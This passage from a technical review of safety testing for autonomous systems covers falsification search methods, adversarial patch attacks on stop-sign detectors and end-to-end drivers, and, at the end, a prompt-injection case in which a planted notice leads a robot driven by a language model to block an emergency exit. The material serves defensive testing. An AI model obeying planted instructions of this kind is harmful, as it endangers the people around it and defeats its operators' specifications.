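where $\bar r_i$ is the rule's average payout, $n_i$ the number of simulations spent on it, $N$ the total for all rules, and $c$ a constant. Suppose $c = 0.2$ and the search has used 20 simulations:

| Rule | Simulations | Average payout | UCB1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep two metres away | 12 | 0.6 | 0.74 |
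| Stay in the lane | 3 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Make progress | 5 | 0.2 | 0.42 |

The algorithm uses the next simulation to test the lane rule, even though the distance rule has given better results so far, because three simulations are too few to judge the lane rule. Once the car breaks a rule, the tester should remove that rule and divide the remaining simulations among the others. Otherwise the algorithm may keep testing a rule the car has already broken.

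### Disturbances as moves in a game

The methods so far fix the scene before each run starts. Some failures, however, depend on a sequence of small disturbances during the run, such as changes in a pedestrian's pace or sensor errors. A search that can disturb four sensor readings at each of 24 steps has to choose 96 numbers, and the most harmful error at step 10 depends on where the cars are by then.

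Adaptive stress testing handles this by treating the test as a Markov decision process. At each step, an adversary program receives the current state of the simulation and chooses a disturbance, which helps to determine the next state. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) explains that the method uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely failures under a given probability model. In a typical version, the adversary's reward is

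$$\sum_t \ln p(u_t \mid s_t) - \text{penalty if the run ends without a failure}$$

where $u_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $s_t$ the state. The penalty grows with the distance by which the run missed a failure, which tells the adversary whether it is getting closer.

If sensor errors follow a normal distribution, an error of $z$ standard deviations lowers the log probability by $z^2/2$ compared with no error. A crash that takes one error of 4 standard deviations therefore lowers it by 8, while a crash that takes four errors of 1.5 standard deviations lowers it by $4 \times 1.125 = 4.5$. The second crash is about 33 times as likely, since $e^{3.5} \approx 33$. Without the likelihood term, the adversary could produce a crash with enormous errors that no working sensor makes. The penalty for not causing a crash also has to be large enough, because if it were only 3, the adversary would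 do best to leave the sensor alone.

The method suits problems in which timing matters and the tester has a credible model of the disturbances. Its weakness is that the failures it finds lack variety, because the adversary gets the highest reward by repeating the most likely failure it has found.

### Learning to generate many different failures

Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into samples that resemble their training data, offer a way to collect varied failures. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, trained one to generate sequences of disturbances. Their procedure, DiFS, resembles the cross-entropy method. It generates a batch of sequences, simulates them, keeps the 30% or 50% of runs closest to failure along with earlier runs that were at least as close, and retrains the model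 on the runs it kept. Unlike a normal distribution, which has only one centre, a diffusion model can represent several separate clusters.

They compared three methods on five problems, using the same number of simulations for each. In the two largest, a spacecraft had to land on a pad despite sensor noise (400 numbers to choose), and an F-16's autopilot had to pull out of a dive (1,200 numbers):

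| Method | Lander: samples that fail | Lander: coverage | F-16: samples that fail | F-16: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, two normal distributions | 0% | – | 42% | 34% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% | 41% | 0.2% |
| DiFS | 67% | 88% | 69% | 98% |

Coverage is the share of real failures that have a generated failure close by. To measure it, Delecki and colleagues built a reference set of failures by plain random sampling. For the lander, this took two billion simulations and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core, while DiFS used 100,000 simulations. Adaptive stress testing produced the most landing failures, with a 91% failure rate, but nearly all of them were alike, so it was poorly suited to finding the lander's different weaknesses.

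In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Wang, Schlichting and colleagues extended the approach to a junction where the cars' starting positions and speeds vary. They trained a separate model for each direction from which the other car could arrive. When that car came from the south, random sampling produced 1,028 collisions in 707.2 million simulations. The cross-entropy method found no collisions, while 21.34% of the diffusion model's samples led to one, with a coverage of 80%.

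The results for the other directions were less impressive. For a car from the north, only 0.48% of the diffusion model's samples caused a collision, against 1.30% for cross-entropy, though its coverage was much better (90% against 48%). For a car from the west, its coverage was only 43%. The researchers chose a level of sensor noise at which failures would not be too rare, so the results don't indicate how often a real car would crash. In both studies, the systems under test were simple controllers without a camera or an object detector. There is good evidence that diffusion models find varied failures under disturbances of this kind, but it does not yet cover the errors of a neural network that processes images.

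### Estimating the probability of failure

A search that concentrates on dangerous scenes finds more failures than a car would meet on the road, so the share of runs that fail is not the failure probability. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws $N$ scenes from a distribution $q$ that favours dangerous ones, then weights each failure by how much less often the scene occurs in traffic:

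$$\hat P_{fail} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(\theta_i)}{q(\theta_i)}\, \mathbf{1}\{\rho(\theta_i) < 0\}$$

Suppose low sun dazzles the camera in one scene in 1,000, and the tester simulates low sun in half of all scenes. Out of 1,000 simulations, 100 fail, all of them with low sun. Each failure has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. The estimated failure rate is $100 \times 0.002 / 1000 = 0.0002$, or one failure in 5,000 scenes, although 10% of the simulations failed.

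Plain random sampling needs about $1/(P_{fail}\,\varepsilon^2)$ simulations for a relative error of $\varepsilon$. For a 10% error, that is 500,000 simulations here, while the weighted estimate reaches about the same accuracy with 1,000.

However, the estimate is unreliable if $q$ gives too little probability to a way of failing. One failure without low sun would have a weight of $0.999/0.5$, or about 2, and would raise the estimate from 0.0002 to 0.0022. A tester who stopped before finding that failure would report a probability that is far too low, with a misleadingly small margin of error.

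*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) was an early large application to driving. The team simulated a highway and a car whose neural network worked from sensor data, and treated the whole driving system as a black box. To obtain $p$, they trained models of human drivers on recorded American highway traffic. They measured danger by the shortest time to collision during a run. They then used the cross-entropy method to find $q$, but changed the update shown earlier so that each dangerous scene counted in proportion to $p/q$, which keeps the search from drifting towards scenes that hardly ever occur.

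In the pedestrian example, this change would matter from the second batch on. Suppose the second batch comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 12 seconds and a standard deviation of 2, and the best two delays are 11 and 13 seconds. With the original distribution centered on 10 seconds, their weights are 1 and 0.37, so the weighted mean is about 11.5 seconds, while the unweighted mean is 12.

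O'Kelly and colleagues found 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain random sampling did, and the advantage grew as the events became rarer. The gain is modest compared with the diffusion results, but they searched a far more complicated simulation and obtained probabilities from it. They acknowledge that such a probability is meaningful only if $p$ describes real traffic. Their recordings showed human drivers reacting to one another, so they contained no information about how people behave around a self-driving car.

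### Comparing tools in a competition

Papers that introduce a search method usually compare it with a few other methods that the researchers chose. ARCH-COMP, an annual competition, has tested falsification tools on a shared set of systems since 2017. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, in which each tool had ten attempts to violate each requirement, with a limit of 1,500 simulations per attempt. An independent checker replayed many of the reported failures.

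Three of the tools correspond to methods described above. ConBO-LS uses Bayesian optimisation. ForeSee uses UCB1 to choose which part of a formula to work on. CRLFal trains an adversary by reinforcement learning, with a reward at every step for disturbances that contribute to a violation. A fourth tool, GLLMPro, instead asks a language model, GPT-5, to propose the next inputs. The table gives the number of successful attempts and the average number of simulations in those attempts:

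| Requirement | Random | ConBO-LS | ForeSee | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car's speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0/10 | 5/10, 1,132 | 8/10, 473 | 10/10, 31 | 10/10, 1 |
| If engine speed stays low, the car stays below 50 for 8 seconds | 10/10, 472 | 6/10, 782 | 10/10, 252 | 10/10, 53 | 9/10, 317 |
| A rule with nested time limits on the gaps between five cars | 10/10, 37 | 10/10, 32 | 10/10, 52 | 10/10, 4.5 | 7/10, 251 |
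| A pacemaker's count of beats stays within limits | 6/10, 576 | 10/10, 201 | 0/10 | – | 10/10, 4.8 |

The averages leave out failed attempts, so tools that often fail look more efficient than they are. ForeSee averaged 473 simulations over its eight successful attempts at the first requirement. If its two failed attempts each used the full 1,500, it used about 850 simulations for each violation it found. The comparison also puts ConBO-LS at a disadvantage, because it had to split 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a system.

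CRLFal has the most consistent results in the table, even though its designers limited it to 100 simulations per attempt. It also found violations of another rule for the five cars in eight of ten attempts, using about 44 simulations, while random sampling found none. But its team submitted results for only two of the systems, so its performance on the rest is unknown.

GLLMPro, the newest kind of tool, prompts a language model with the requirement, a description of the system's inputs, and the robustness values of earlier tests. The model returns up to eight candidates, and the tool discards any that break the input limits or repeat an earlier test. For the speed requirement, the first simulation found a violation every time. This is plausible, since anyone who knows what a throttle and a brake do would try full throttle and no brake, whereas random inputs rarely hold that combination for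 long enough. For the nested rule, GLLMPro did worse than random sampling.

The prompts kept the original signal names, and the car model comes from a benchmark that has been public for about a decade. GPT-5 may therefore have learned the answers from published papers. A fairer test would rename the signals and change the constants. The language model is probably most useful for proposing the first few scenes. Another method can then take over if the robustness value stops falling.

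ARIsTEO, another entrant, is designed for systems that take hours to simulate. It builds a fast approximation of the system from a few runs, searches the approximation for violations, and checks any it finds on the original. If the original passes, ARIsTEO uses that run to correct the approximation. This saved few simulations on the four requirements in the table, and ARIsTEO failed to find a violation in all ten attempts at the first requirement and six of ten at the second.

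Another entrant, Part-X, divides the input space into regions and estimates what share of the space violates the requirement, but its bounds on that share need checking. For a rule about second gear, Part-X found a violation in all ten attempts, and random sampling needed only 74 simulations on average to find one, which suggests that about 1.4% of the space fails. Yet Part-X's lower and upper bounds, at 95% confidence, were both zero.

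Khandait and colleagues declare no winner. The teams ran the tools on their own computers, some adjusted them for each requirement, and several left out requirements. None of the tools tried on the steam condenser, a system with a neural-network controller, found a violation. The benchmark systems don't process camera images, so a tester using a driving simulator should run a small comparison on it that includes random sampling.

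### When a search stalls

A search that has stopped making progress still uses up simulations, so the tester should plot the robustness values as they come in. A later section discusses what can be concluded about safety when a search finds no failures. The plots can reveal three faults in the search itself.

If 200 different scenes all score exactly 1,000, the objective is flat because the parameters are not affecting the part of the formula that sets the score. In the earlier rule about engine speed and road speed, the engine term hid every change in road speed. The tester should record which predicate and which time step determined each score. If the same predicate always determines the score, rescaling the terms or using a bandit algorithm can help. If the trigger of an if-then rule never occurs, the search should look for the trigger first and then for a wrong response.

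If the scores vary but the best one stops improving, the search may be stuck near a scene that is closer to a violation than its neighbours but still safe. The tester can restart the search far away or reserve perhaps a fifth of the simulations for random scenes. The scores may also be noisy. When Fremont and colleagues simulated the same test five times, Apollo drove differently each time, although the simulator itself was deterministic. If repeated runs of one scene differ by half a metre, an improvement of 0.2 metres is meaningless, and the tester needs to average several runs of each promising scene.

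**Near-duplicates.** Fifty failures may be one failure repeated with slightly different numbers. To check, the tester can rescale every parameter to run from 0 to 1 and compute each new failure's distance to the nearest earlier one. Rejecting only exact repeats is not enough. GLLMPro, for example, compares candidates to 14 digits, so it treats a change in the tenth decimal place as a new test. In the cross-entropy method, setting a minimum standard deviation keeps the batches from collapsing onto a point. The tester can also penalize scenes close to known failures, start several searches in different places, or switch to a sampler designed for variety, such as DiFS.

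**Failures only at the edge.** Suppose the pedestrian's delay may range from 7 to 15 seconds and every failure has a delay of almost exactly 15. The range may have cut off a larger group of failures, so the tester should extend the limit if it was arbitrary. If the limit is physical, as with full throttle, failures there are genuine. The sampler can also cause the pattern. With a mean of 14.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 1, about 31% of samples exceed 15, and a program that resets them to the limit will test the same delay repeatedly. Redrawing those samples avoids this.

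Sometimes the edge is possible but very unlikely, for example when every parameter takes its most extreme value at once. Corso and colleagues give a cost function that makes such scenes less attractive:

$$c(\theta) = \rho(\theta) - \lambda\, p(\theta)$$

A larger constant $\lambda$ makes the search favour likely scenes more strongly. Because the extra term can make the cost negative for a safe run, the tester has to use $\rho$ alone to decide whether the run failed.

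## Aiming pixel and patch attacks at the whole system

The searches described so far run the whole system in simulation. An attacker who designs a printed patch normally follows gradients through the detector alone. Few researchers have checked whether the patch makes the car do anything wrong. Shen and colleagues found system-level tests in a quarter of the works they surveyed, and in only 7.4% of those on camera object detection.

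### Five stop-sign attacks and no violations

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether published attacks that hide a stop sign from a detector would make a car drive past the sign. The attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) all put a pattern on the sign itself. The researchers printed the signs at full size, set them up beside a road, and filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away. They then ran the detectors on the videos to get a detection rate for each of nine distance ranges.

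The simulator gave the car the true position of the sign, but the researchers deleted the sign from individual frames at random, at the rate they had measured for that distance. The rest of the car's software consisted of an object tracker, a planner from Apollo, and standard controllers for speed and steering. The researchers did ten runs at each speed and counted a run as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

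| Attack | Detector | Average hiding rate (component level) | Violations at 25, 30 and 35 mph (system level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| SIB | YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

The tracker and the braking distance explain this. A tracker starts following a sign after a few detections in a row and drops it only after a few misses in a row (four detections and six misses with Apollo's settings). Braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. The attack works only if the tracker is not following the sign when the car reaches that distance. According to Wang and colleagues, whether the detector sees the sign after that hardly matters, because a car that has not braked by then can no longer stop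 before the line.

At 30 mph, the last stretch that matters is between 20 and 15 metres from the sign. There, YOLO v3 still detected the sign with the SIB pattern in 90.4% of frames. A camera running at 20 frames per second records about seven frames on this stretch. If the misses are independent, the probability that YOLO v3 misses the sign in all of six particular frames is $0.096^6$, less than one in a million.

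The average hiding rates also overstate the attacks' strength. YOLO v2 never detected even a clean sign from more than 20 metres away, yet the five distance ranges beyond 20 metres count as almost complete successes for RP2 and account for most of its 71.2% average. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLO v2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one.

Some of the zeros are also doubtful. A later table in the same paper covers only settings where a clean sign never led to a violation, and it omits YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. The omissions suggest that the car ran the clean sign in those settings too, which conflicts with the zeros reported for them earlier.

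The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. The researchers repeated the test of FTE on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with three tracker settings, each with hard and gentle braking. The original attack never succeeded when the car braked at 6 metres per second squared. At 3.4 metres per second squared, it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of another driving system. A car braking that gently needs 36 metres to stop, and at that distance the attack hid the sign in every frame. However, YOLO v5 detected even a clean sign in only a quarter of frames at 36 metres, and the comparison doesn't include violation rates for a clean sign.

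Deleting detections at random treats the frames as independent. In a real video, misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, and consecutive misses make a tracker drop a sign. The simulation may therefore have understated what the original attacks can do.

### Putting the braking distance into the optimisation

The original attacks solve a problem of this form:

$$\min_p\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{S}}\big[L(M(p, O, s, B))\big]$$

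Here $M$ puts the patch $p$ on the object $O$, scales the object to $s$ pixels, and places it in front of a background $B$. The loss $L$ is low when the detector misses the object. Because a sign looks larger as the car approaches, the attacker averages the loss over sizes $s$ drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{S}$. Earlier attacks drew the sizes uniformly from a wide range, and nothing in the problem depends on how the car drives.

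Wang and colleagues' design, SysAdv, keeps the loss and changes $\mathcal{S}$ in two ways. It includes only the sizes that correspond to distances between the car's minimum braking distance and the farthest distance at which the detector picks up a clean sign. Within this range, it samples each size as often as it would appear to a moving camera.

Suppose a sign measures 100 pixels at 10 metres, 50 at 20 metres and 25 at 40 metres. A car approaching at constant speed spends twice as long between 40 and 20 metres as between 20 and 10. The sign grows by 25 pixels on the first stretch and 50 on the second, so each pixel of growth takes four times as many frames on the first. In general, the number of frames in which the sign measures about $s$ pixels is proportional to $1/s^2$, so the sign is small in most frames.

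Narrowing the range of sizes helps because a single pattern cannot work equally well at every size. In simulation, a version of RP2 optimised for sizes from 30 to 416 pixels hid the sign in at most 6.1% of frames between 5 and 20 metres. A version optimised for 30 to 100 pixels hid it in 37% to 81% of frames, depending on distance. The wide-range version did better below 5 metres, where it is too late for the car to stop.

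The detection rates for YOLO v5 show where SysAdv made a difference:

| Distance (m) | Clean sign | FTE | FTE with SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 100% | 95.7% |
| 15–20 | 100% | 99.7% | 52.8% |
| 20–25 | 98.7% | 88.2% | 6.6% |
| 25–30 | 89.4% | 48.4% | 0.3% |
| 30–35 | 52.3% | 3.9% | 0% |

At 35 mph, the car has to start braking about 20 metres from the line. With the original attack, the detector sees the sign in most frames just before that point, but with SysAdv it hardly ever does. Averaged over all distances, the hiding rate rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%, while the violation rate at 35 mph went from zero to 100%. The researchers also tested each change alone:

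| Attack, detector and speed | Original | Realistic frequencies only | Critical range only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2, 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5, 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

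On average, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points. The attack was weakest at low speed, because a slow car can brake late and the pattern has to work on a large, close sign. The 10% violation rate for YOLO v5 at 25 mph is one run in ten, and it required an additional loss term.

SysAdv is a directed search, but the specification affects only the choice of sign sizes for the optimisation. The loss still rewards hiding the sign in single frames, and no gradient passes through the tracker or the brakes. The method therefore takes little compute, since an attacker needs two distances and doesn't have to simulate the car during the optimisation.

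The researchers also tried a patterned T-shirt that hides a pedestrian from the detector. The original attack led to collisions in about 47% of runs, and SysAdv raised this to 82%. The paper gives no collision rates for an ordinary shirt, so some of these collisions might have happened without the pattern. Still, the stop-sign result doesn't show that component-level attacks are generally harmless. All of these attacks required full access to the detector, and the researchers did not test them on a complete real car.

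### Sign recognition in commercial cars

Many cars on sale recognise traffic signs and show them to the driver. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried the same three hiding attacks on four such cars, all from model year 2023 or 2024. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. This tested the sign-recognition function at the system level but did not require the cars to brake.

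The makers' models are secret, so the researchers computed the patterns on two public detectors and relied on them to work on the cars too. They tested 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign type, with three runs each. Every run failed in 28 combinations and succeeded in the other two, which were both attacks on the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to other models. Three runs are too few to show whether an attack works in any single combination, because one that works 60% of the time would still fail all three runs about 6% of the time.

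The researchers also tested whether the cars stored signs they could no longer detect. They showed a stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present and kept it in memory until they had passed it, whereas a tracker drops an object within about three seconds.

With such a memory, an attack that hides a sign must work every time the car could detect it, while an attack that creates a false sign only has to work once. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to register a sign. An attack with a 70% chance of hiding the sign each time has about a 3% chance ($0.7^{10}$) of hiding it all ten times. An attack with only a 10% chance of making a false sign appear each time has about a 65% chance ($1 - 0.9^{10}$) of succeeding at least once.

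Wang and colleagues turn this into two system-level measures. If $h_j$ and $a_j$ are the rates at which the two attacks succeed at the $j$-th of $m$ chances, then

$$P_{hide} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} h_j, \qquad P_{appear} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - a_j)$$

The number of chances is $m = d/(vt)$, where $d$ is the distance from which the detector can detect the sign, $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ is the time it takes to memorise a sign. If the success rate per chance is the same for both attacks, hiding a sign is never easier than inventing one, because hiding must succeed every time and inventing only has to succeed once.

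But neighbouring frames are correlated, as in the earlier example of a car in fog. If all ten chances always turned out alike, the probabilities would return to 70% and 10%. Real values should lie in between, so the formulas probably exaggerate the gap.

They are also sensitive to $t$, which the researchers know only to be at most one second. For a sign visible from 30 metres and a car at 30 mph, a memory that forms in one second leaves about two chances, and a 70% hiding rate succeeds 45% of the time. If one frame is enough, there are about 45 chances and the attack practically never succeeds. Wang and colleagues averaged over values from 0.05 seconds to one second and over three speeds:

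| Hiding attack | Average per frame | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

SIB also has a version that makes a detector report a sign that isn't there. Judged by single frames, its hiding attack was about three times as successful as this appearing attack. With memory, the appearing attack was more successful, at 87.6%. Memory also explains why a refinement that improved the per-frame rate of another appearing attack by 22% raised its success with memory only from 98.2% to 100%. All of these figures come from public detectors, because the researchers didn't test appearing attacks on the cars.

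Memory may not be the main reason the hiding attacks failed on real cars. The one car that showed no memory for stop signs resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that two attacks fooled did have such a memory. It is at least as plausible that the attack patterns did not carry over to the carmakers' models. The low test speed also made the attacks harder, because a car at 5 mph takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, so an attack must keep working for much longer than on a normal road.

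A tester who concentrates on missed signs would overlook the easier attack, which is to make the system detect a stop sign that isn't there. To find the consequences of that attack, the tester needs a specification with a rule against unjustified stops, like the one Wan and colleagues used for planners.

### Turning a specification into a label

SysAdv was built for objects that a car approaches. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) describes a more general tool, DNNF, developed by Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer. DNNF converts a network and a specified property of its inputs and outputs into robustness problems, which ordinary attacks on classifiers can then try to solve.

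An invented brake controller shows the idea. A network receives the gap $g$ to the car ahead in metres and the speed $v$ in metres per second, and outputs a braking command $b$ between 0 and 1. The specification requires $b \ge 0.5$ whenever the gap is between 5 and 20 metres and the speed between 10 and 30 metres per second. The conversion has two parts:

1. Rescale both inputs to run from −1 to 1. The permitted inputs now form a max-norm ball of radius 1 around the midpoint, a gap of 12.5 metres and a speed of 20.
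2. Add a final layer with two scores, $b$ for the label "satisfied" and 0.5 for the label "violated". The higher score decides the label.

The extended network is a classifier, and changing its label from "satisfied" to "violated" within the ball is the same as finding a counterexample. Suppose the original network computes $b = 0.3 + 0.02v - 0.01g$. At the midpoint, $b = 0.575$, so the label is "satisfied". Braking weakens as the speed falls and the gap grows, so one gradient-sign step of size 1 moves the input to a speed of 10 and a gap of 20, where $b = 0.3$ and the label is "violated".

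Each way of breaking a specification can become a separate problem. DNNF can also handle requirements that relate outputs to inputs, for instance that the speed a network outputs must not exceed the speed limit it receives.

The conversion adds no knowledge of the car, so a weak braking command still counts only as a component error. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gets closer to the system level by training a network on data to stand in for a whole cyber-physical system. It then uses DNNF to apply attacks such as the gradient-sign method to this network. As with ARIsTEO's approximation, the tester has to replay any counterexample on the original system.

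### Attacking a whole run instead of single actions

A control policy $\pi$ chooses an action at every step from what it observes. The simplest way to attack it is to change each observation $o_t$ so that the action differs as much as possible from the one the policy would otherwise choose. This treats every step as a separate picture. An attacker who cares about the outcome of the run instead minimises the return, which is the total reward the policy collects:

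$$\min_{\delta_0, \dots, \delta_T}\ \sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t) \quad \text{with } a_t = \pi(o_t + \delta_t),\ \|\delta_t\| \le \varepsilon$$

The states $s_t$ depend on all earlier actions, so a disturbance can be worthwhile because of what it makes possible later.

The lane-keeping car from the discussion of contracts shows the difference. Each second, it corrects half of its perceived distance from the centre of the lane. It starts in the centre and must stay within 0.8 metres of it, and an attacker can falsify the perceived distance by 0.9 metres in either direction. Both directions change the action by 0.45 metres, so they are equally effective in an attack on single actions. If the attacker alternates between them, the errors largely cancel and the car never strays more than 0.45 metres from the centre. If the attacker always falsifies in the same direction, the car moves to 0.45, 0.68,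 0.79 and then 0.84 metres from the centre, which puts it outside the safe zone after four seconds.

The attacker can train an adversary by reinforcement learning, as in adaptive stress testing, except that a norm, rather than likelihood, limits the disturbances. This can take many simulated runs. If the attacker can use the policy's value function, an estimate of future reward that many training methods produce, an option that needs less computation is to pick, at each step, the disturbance that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value. This works only as well as the estimate, which may be poor in dangerous states that the policy rarely visited in training.

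A system can earn a low return without violating its specification. Suppose a car earns one point per metre and loses 100 points for a collision. Keeping the car from starting a 500-metre trip lowers its return by 500 points, so the adversary has more reason to stall the car than to crash it. A tester who wants to find collisions can replace the return with the robustness value of the safety rule, computed at the end of the run.

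### Closed-loop attacks on end-to-end drivers

The stop-sign attacks targeted cars with a separate detector and tracker. In end-to-end driving, a neural network turns sensor data directly into a planned path or steering and braking, so there is no list of objects for a tracker to repair. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) attacked two end-to-end models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA driving simulator. The attacks did not use the models' internals or aim at any particular failure. One imitated the blur that sound waves can cause in a stabilised camera, another added faint traces of ghost objects, and a third added coloured stripes like those from electromagnetic interference. The models' other sensors kept working.

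The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for a collision with a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A selection of the results shows how uneven the damage was:

| Attack | Frames attacked | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | all | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| Blur | every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
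| Blur | every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Ghost objects (smaller limit) | all | 23.4 | 70 |
| Ghost objects (smaller limit) | every 4th | 1.1 | 70 |
| Ghost objects (smaller limit) | every 11th | 60 | 42 |
| Stripes (high severity) | all | 0.26 | 60 |
| Stripes (high severity) | every 4th | 100 | 12.6 |
| Stripes (high severity) | every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |

Blurring every frame severely hurt both drivers' performance, and blurring fewer frames did less harm. The stripes followed no such pattern. Against Transfuser, putting stripes on every fourth frame had no effect, but putting them on every eleventh lowered the score to 21.6. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether a stripe happens to cover something important.

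Chance probably explains much of the rest, and only the largest differences in the table are convincing. All the tests used one route of 1,130 metres, and many scores are exact products of infraction factors, as expected from single runs. Three collisions with vehicles, for example, give a score of 21.6. Interfuser did better under some attacks than without one, because it drove so cautiously on the undisturbed route that it ran out of time.

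The score also combines infractions with failure to make progress. With stripes on every frame, Transfuser covered 0.26% of the route and committed no infractions, yet it scored far below the 13 that a car would earn by finishing the route with four collisions. A search that minimised this score could therefore favour stalling the car over making it crash.

These results don't contradict the stop-sign study. An attacker who can disturb whole camera images has far more freedom than one who puts a pattern on a sign, and neither driver depends on a single object that the attack must hide. Interfuser, which has a safety controller that restricts its actions, generally lost less than Transfuser. That fits the stop-sign result, in which the software behind the detector made up for many of the detector's errors. However, two drivers are too few to isolate the controller's effect.

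*Off the Rails* (2026) comes closer to directed search because it optimises patches to make end-to-end planners choose paths that collide. On one recorded drive, the patch had a 100% success rate against all four planners. A random texture also reached 100% against one of them without changing that planner's collision rate, so the success rate alone would have been misleading. The planners never left the road or drove the wrong way. The tests used NAVSIM, which evaluates a planned path over a few seconds of recorded traffic and doesn't feed the planner new images as the car moves. They are therefore closer to system-level tests than measurements of detection rate are, but they are not fully closed-loop.

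*UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) stays with recorded video and computes one faint disturbance for an entire recording to change both steering and acceleration. The average steering error ranged from 3.54 to 29 degrees, depending on the driving system attacked. A recording can't show whether such errors add up or cancel out, as in the lane-keeping example, because the next frame doesn't depend on the steering.

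An attack can also use other traffic instead of pixels. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested the end-to-end drivers UniAD and VAD in a closed loop with adversarial vehicles around them. Both passed the paper's example without these vehicles, and their performance over the whole test fell markedly with them.

Real hardware adds effects that a simulator can miss. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) attacked small robot cars moving at one to two metres per second, and they cite the stop-sign study as a main reason for doing so. They assume the attacker has already broken into the car's software. An iterative norm-ball attack changed the steering, and computing it on the car's own processor also slowed the control loop and lowered the frame rate. Such a delay can matter even when the network's output is correct. It would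 not show up in a test that applies precomputed changes while the simulator waits for the driver's response, as CARLA did in the experiments by Sahu and colleagues.

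## Testing robots and software agents built on language models

In the cars described so far, the component error is usually a missed or invented object. When a language model controls a robot or a computer, the component's output is text, such as a plan or a command, and other software turns that text into movements or changes to files. A dangerous plan is a component error that becomes a system-level violation only when the robot or software agent carries it out.

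### One planted notice, four stages

Suppose a warehouse robot has to carry a crate to shelf 4. Someone has put up a notice telling robots to leave their crates in front of the emergency exit, and the specification requires the exit to stay clear. The robot's camera reads the notice correctly, so perception has made no error. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of attacks and defences, distinguish four stages that such an attack has to pass:

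1. Acceptance: the model treats the notice as an instruction, not as part of the scenery.
2. Planning: the destination in the plan changes from the shelf to the exit.
3. Action: the software issues a command to drive to the exit.
4. Final state: the crate stands in front of the exit.

The attack can fail at any of these steps. The model may mention the notice and still plan a trip to the shelf. A separate program may reject the plan because the exit is a forbidden zone, or a pallet may block the robot's path. Of the 61 defences Liu and colleagues collected, 46 deal at least partly with the actions, code or commands a model issues, and 22 deal at least partly with its plans. They warn that a checker built on the same model as the planner may share its weaknesses.

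They define one attack success rate (ASR) for plans and another for outcomes. Let $N$ be the number of runs, $p_i$ the plan in run $i$, $x_i^{final}$ the state of the world at the end of that run, and $G_a$ the attacker's goal. Then

$$\text{P-ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[p_i \models G_a], \qquad \text{E-ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_i^{final} \models G_a]$$

P-ASR is the share of runs whose plan serves the attacker's goal, and E-ASR is the share that end with the goal achieved. Ten invented runs of the warehouse robot show how the two can differ:

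| Runs | Notice accepted | Plan leads to the exit | Command issued | Crate blocks the exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | no | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no |
| 5–6 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 7 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 8–9 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 10 | no | no | no | yes |

Five plans lead to the exit, so P-ASR is 50%. Three runs end with a blocked exit, so E-ASR is 30%. Liu and colleagues call the difference of 20 percentage points the transfer gap. The ratio of E-ASR to P-ASR, 0.6, roughly measures how often a changed plan leads to harm.

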